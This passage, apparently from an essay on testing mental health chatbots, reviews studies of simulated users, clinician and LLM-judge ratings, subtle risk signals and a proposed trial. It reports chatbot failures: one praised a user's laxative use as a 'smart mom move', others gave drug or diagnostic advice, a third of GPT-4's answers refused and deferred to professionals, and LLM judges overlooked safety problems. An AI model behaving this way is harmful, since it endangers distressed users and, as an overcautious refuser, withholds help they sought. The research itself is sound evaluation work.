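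The simulated users were less convincing. Clinicians rated the realism of how they communicated at a median of 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and some found them repetitive. The level of disclosure clinicians saw matched the persona's instructions only 36.5% of the time. A persona who was supposed to hide suicidal thoughts might have revealed them readily, which would make the conversation easier than its label indicates.

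The validation study used only ten personas, and Bentley and colleagues have since changed how the simulated users work. All the authors and clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test. Coworkers with the same training may agree with each other more than outsiders would, so Bentley and colleagues recommend repeating the study with clinicians from elsewhere.

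### Add everyday problems

VERA-MH covers only suicide risk, and its personas are mainly based on people in the United States. A full test plan also needs users who want to vent, users who want a plan, and users who need a doctor but are in no immediate danger.

Pairs of scenarios that differ in one fact are especially useful. For example, the user whose manager criticised them could have slept badly for three days in one version and five weeks in the other. The chatbot should suggest a doctor in the second version but may not need to in the first. In another pair, the user ends the same message with either "I just need to get this out" or "please tell me what to do". If the replies barely differ, the chatbot is not responding to what the user wants. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) uses a matched design to test whether chatbots recognise an eating disorder when the user only implies it, and whether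 their caution changes with details such as the user's demographic group.

Some scenarios should come from real messages. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) object that most safety tests use small, simulated test sets whose relation to real use is unknown. Their objection is sound, though several of them work for Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot and so has an interest in how such products are tested. With users' consent, a developer could take the wording from real conversations, remove identifying details and have clinicians mark what each person needed.

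### Use clinicians to find faults that users miss

Users are the best judges of whether a reply felt kind, whether they understood it and whether they could face doing what it suggested. They are less likely to notice a fault that pleases them, such as the endorsements that many of the lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study missed.

Clinicians can judge whether a reply follows good practice. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *CounselBench*, recruited 100 mental health professionals to rate answers to 100 real questions from an online counselling forum. Each question had one answer from GPT-4, one from Llama 3.3, one from Gemini 1.5 Pro and one from a therapist on the forum. Five professionals rated every answer without knowing who had written it, which produced 2,000 evaluations. These are the models' averages:

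| Model | Overall quality (1–5) | Empathy (1–5) | Fit to the person's situation (1–5) | Ratings that flagged medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 4.29 | 4.22 | 4.63 | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 3.37 | 3.46 | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 2.76 | 3.50 | 8% |

Llama's answers received the highest quality ratings but also the most flags for medical advice, meaning guidance that only a licensed professional should give. GPT-4's answers received the fewest flags, but about a third of them were refusals that recommended a professional instead.

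The "medical advice" category is debatable because experts could flag an answer for recommending any therapy technique, including a simple breathing exercise, which is ordinary practical help, unlike naming an antidepressant for someone to take. Li and colleagues had the experts copy out the words they objected to and explain why, so a developer can separate the two cases. Any team that counts medical advice as a fault should do the same.

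Experts also flagged faults that an average score would not reveal. According to *Can ChatGPT Be Your Therapist?* (Tang, 2026), all three models overgeneralised, made unsupported assumptions and gave unconstructive feedback. Llama was the most likely to overgeneralise or judge from little context. The experts often criticised GPT-4 for replies with little relevance to the person's situation, and Gemini for a lack of empathy.

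Ten professionals then wrote 120 questions designed to provoke the faults, and experts checked 1,080 answers from nine models. Some answers recommended particular psychiatric drugs or guessed at a diagnosis, and others called a person's behaviour "not normal". The answers show how a model can fail, but not how often it fails with ordinary users.

CounselBench covers only single answers, and the models it tested are old, but its method of combining scores, quoted words and written reasons is still worth copying.

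### Where LLM judges agree with experts

LLM judges tend to be too generous. Li and colleagues had nine models rate the same answers that the professionals had rated. The models consistently gave higher scores and overlooked safety problems that the professionals identified. RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025) reports that models also rated replies to suicidal thoughts as more appropriate than clinical experts did.

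Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, tested which qualities LLM judges can score reliably. Three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges rated replies to 1,000 messages on seven qualities, including guidance, empathy and safety. The researchers then measured agreement in two ways:

consistency = V<sub>model</sub> / (V<sub>model</sub> + V<sub>error</sub>)

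absolute agreement = V<sub>model</sub> / (V<sub>model</sub> + V<sub>judge</sub> + V<sub>error</sub>)

V<sub>model</sub> is the variance that comes from real differences between the chatbots. V<sub>judge</sub> is the variance that comes from some judges being more generous than others, and V<sub>error</sub> is the remaining variance. If an expert scores three chatbots 2, 3 and 4 and an LLM judge scores them 3, 4 and 5, they rank the chatbots in the same order. V<sub>model</sub> is 1, V<sub>judge</sub> is 0.5 and V<sub>error</sub> is 0, so consistency is 1 but absolute agreement is 0.67.

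| Quality | Consistency with experts | Absolute agreement | Points by which judges scored higher (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85–0.95 | 0.48–0.84 | 0.25–0.77 |
| Empathy | 0.84–0.91 | 0.29–0.50 | 0.58–0.82 |
| Safety | 0.26–0.69 | 0.12–0.60 | 0.12–0.25 |

The judges ranked the models much as the experts did on both guidance and empathy. But their empathy scores were well over half a point too high, and the estimates of consistency were much less certain for empathy than for guidance. With GPT-4o as the judge, the 95% confidence interval for consistency on empathy ran from 0.33 to 0.89. A developer could use such a judge to compare two versions of a chatbot on guidance, but should not assume that an expert would give the same empathy scores.

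These figures compare averages over 1,000 replies, and an individual reply is much harder to score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's empathy ratings had a mean squared error of 1.18. On average, the model scored replies 0.64 points too high, which accounts for 0.41 of that error. Correcting for this bias would leave a mean squared error of 0.77, so its rating of one reply would still typically be about 0.9 points away from the experts' rating.

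The weak result for safety is at least partly due to the experts giving every model an average safety score of at least 4.46, which left little difference between models for the judges to detect. The judges might still recognise a plainly dangerous reply, but the study doesn't show that they would.

Agreement among LLM judges does not show that their ratings are accurate. In *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), three judges from different companies ranked 20 models almost identically on 610 mental health conversations, but all three could be overrating fluent replies.

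Narrow questions seem to make ratings more consistent. Belli and colleagues found this for both clinicians and LLM judges after splitting VERA-MH's rubric into small steps. An LLM judge could answer questions such as "Did the chatbot ask whether the user was safe?" for every conversation. Clinicians would then review all the conversations it failed and a random sample of those it passed, to check for failures it missed.

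### Test long conversations and subtle signals

A user can reveal danger gradually, through remarks that each seem harmless. mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini* (2026) introduced a test called mPACT that focuses on such cases. Clinicians play the users and trained clinicians score the replies, so neither role depends on a language model. The scorers record helpful and harmful behaviour separately and assess whether the chatbot detected the risk, interpreted it correctly and responded well.

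Fifty licensed clinicians designed the suicide test's 300 role plays, each 10 to 15 turns long, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). The six models tested generally did well when the risk was explicit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, and GPT-5.2 was the most consistent at avoiding harm. But GeekWire reports that evaluators found GPT-5.2 was not always proactive enough and Gemini 2.5 Flash was weaker on early warning signs.

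All the models did worse on eating disorders, which people often describe as dieting, fitness or self-discipline. In one conversation, a user mentioned adding a laxative to a protein smoothie. The model called this a "smart mom move" and asked for the brand. A checklist that only counted tactics would have recorded the praise and the question, but not the failure to address the laxative.

mpathic sells evaluation services to AI companies and works with several laboratories whose models it may have tested. mpathic says it applies the same standards whatever the commercial relationship. Its announcement ranks the models but gives no scores, margins of error or rates of agreement between clinicians, so the results are better evidence of where chatbots fail than of which one is best. Newer models have also replaced those it tested.

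Fifteen turns are still few compared with months of nightly conversations. Testers should put the same warning sign early in one conversation, midway through another and after 40 messages in a third. If the chatbot keeps a memory, they should also spread some conversations over several days. VERA-MH treats every conversation as new, so it cannot test whether a chatbot remembers what a user disclosed days earlier.

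A long test should also record whether the chatbot keeps inviting the user to talk. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as users sent more signals of risk. A user who has just confided something difficult could take this as rejection. Testers can count these invitations at each turn, along with repeated tactics and new endorsements.

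Detecting rare failures takes many runs, because a model can answer the same message differently each time. If a chatbot fails badly in 1% of conversations, 200 independent conversations would contain no bad failures about 13% of the time. Two conversations with each of 100 personas are not fully independent, so the real chance of missing the problem is probably higher. Finding no failures in 200 conversations therefore cannot rule out a problem that would affect thousands of people in a popular product.

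### Measure what happens to people

MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) argues that the real question is whether chatbots make things better or worse. None of the tests above can answer it, because a clinician's opinion of a reply doesn't show what happens to the user afterward.

Before the first conversation, researchers should ask participants how distressed they are, what they want to change, and whom they already talk to. They can then follow up after a day, a week and a month:

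| Outcome | What to ask or record |
|---|---|
| Distress | The same standard questionnaire each time, including some time after the last conversation |
| Steps taken | Whether the person did what they had planned, and whether it helped |
| Contact with care | Whether they contacted a service, got an appointment and attended it |
| Dependence | Whether they tried and failed to cut down, lost sleep to the chatbot or put off talking to other people |

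Hours of use alone are a poor measure of dependence. One person may use a chatbot for three hours to prepare for a difficult meeting and then stop, while another uses it for ten minutes every night to avoid such a meeting. Contact with care can also be a misleading measure, since a chatbot that sends everyone to a doctor would increase appointments without helping most users. Researchers should therefore compare the care each person contacted with what that person needed at the start.

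Participants should also rate the conversation right after it ends. If those ratings don't predict distress or completed steps a month later, the developer has a strong reason to stop using them as the main measure of success.

### A trial that varies validation and practical help

A randomised trial could separate the effects of validation and practical help by assigning adults with everyday problems to one of four versions of a chatbot. In the example below, the user has just said they are doing two people's work and have a corrected report due at noon.

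| | Without practical help | With practical help |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral acknowledgement** | "You're covering two jobs, and the report is due at noon. What else happened today?" | "You're covering two jobs, and the report is due at noon. You could email your manager tonight to say it's coming. How does that sound?" |
| **Validation** | "Anyone would be worn out by two jobs, and the report is due at noon. What else happened today?" | "Anyone would be worn out by two jobs, and the report is due at noon. You could email your manager tonight to say it's coming. How does that sound?" |

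All four versions would ask equally good questions early on, so that the advice could fit the person. Replies should also be about the same length, because differences in length might affect how participants respond. Clinicians who did not know which version each participant had used would score a sample of conversations to check that the versions differed as planned.

The main outcomes would be distress after a month and whether participants had taken the step they had chosen. The design could also show whether validation makes practical help more effective. If F is the average fall in distress, the extra benefit of combining them is

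(F<sub>both</sub> − F<sub>practical help</sub>) − (F<sub>validation</sub> − F<sub>neither</sub>)

Suppose distress falls by 7 points when a chatbot offers both validation and practical help, 4 with practical help alone, 3 with validation alone and 2 with neither. Validation adds 3 points to the reduction when the chatbot also offers practical help, but only 1 point when it doesn't. Combining the two therefore reduces distress by 2 points more than it would if their separate effects simply added up.

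Detecting such an extra benefit takes a large trial. To have an 80% chance of finding an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations for validation or practical help, researchers would need about 785 people. For an extra benefit of the same size, they would need about 3,140. If a third dropped out, as in Menzel and colleagues' breakup trial, they would need to recruit about 1,180 and 4,700 people, respectively. Researchers should try to follow up everyone they assigned, including those who stop using the chatbot. Validation might keep unhappy people talking while others leave, which would distort a comparison of only those who stayed.

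Ethics limits how different the four versions can be. The neutral version must be civil, because researchers should not dismiss people's feelings to measure the harm. The versions without practical help must still mention urgent deadlines and suggest a doctor when someone needs one. If a participant asks directly for advice, every version could offer the same short self-help guide. Sharing the guide would make the versions less different, so the trial would probably underestimate the effect of practical help.

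The trial should exclude people with current suicidal thoughts, recent self-harm, psychosis, an eating disorder or a violent partner. Some participants will disclose danger later, and the chatbot should then drop its assigned style, give full crisis help and alert trained staff. Participants should know before they agree to take part that some versions offer less support than others, and everyone should be able to use the full version after the trial.

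Because of these exclusions, the results would not apply to the people at greatest risk. To study this group, researchers could give every participant complete crisis support and randomise only an addition, such as a follow-up message the next day.
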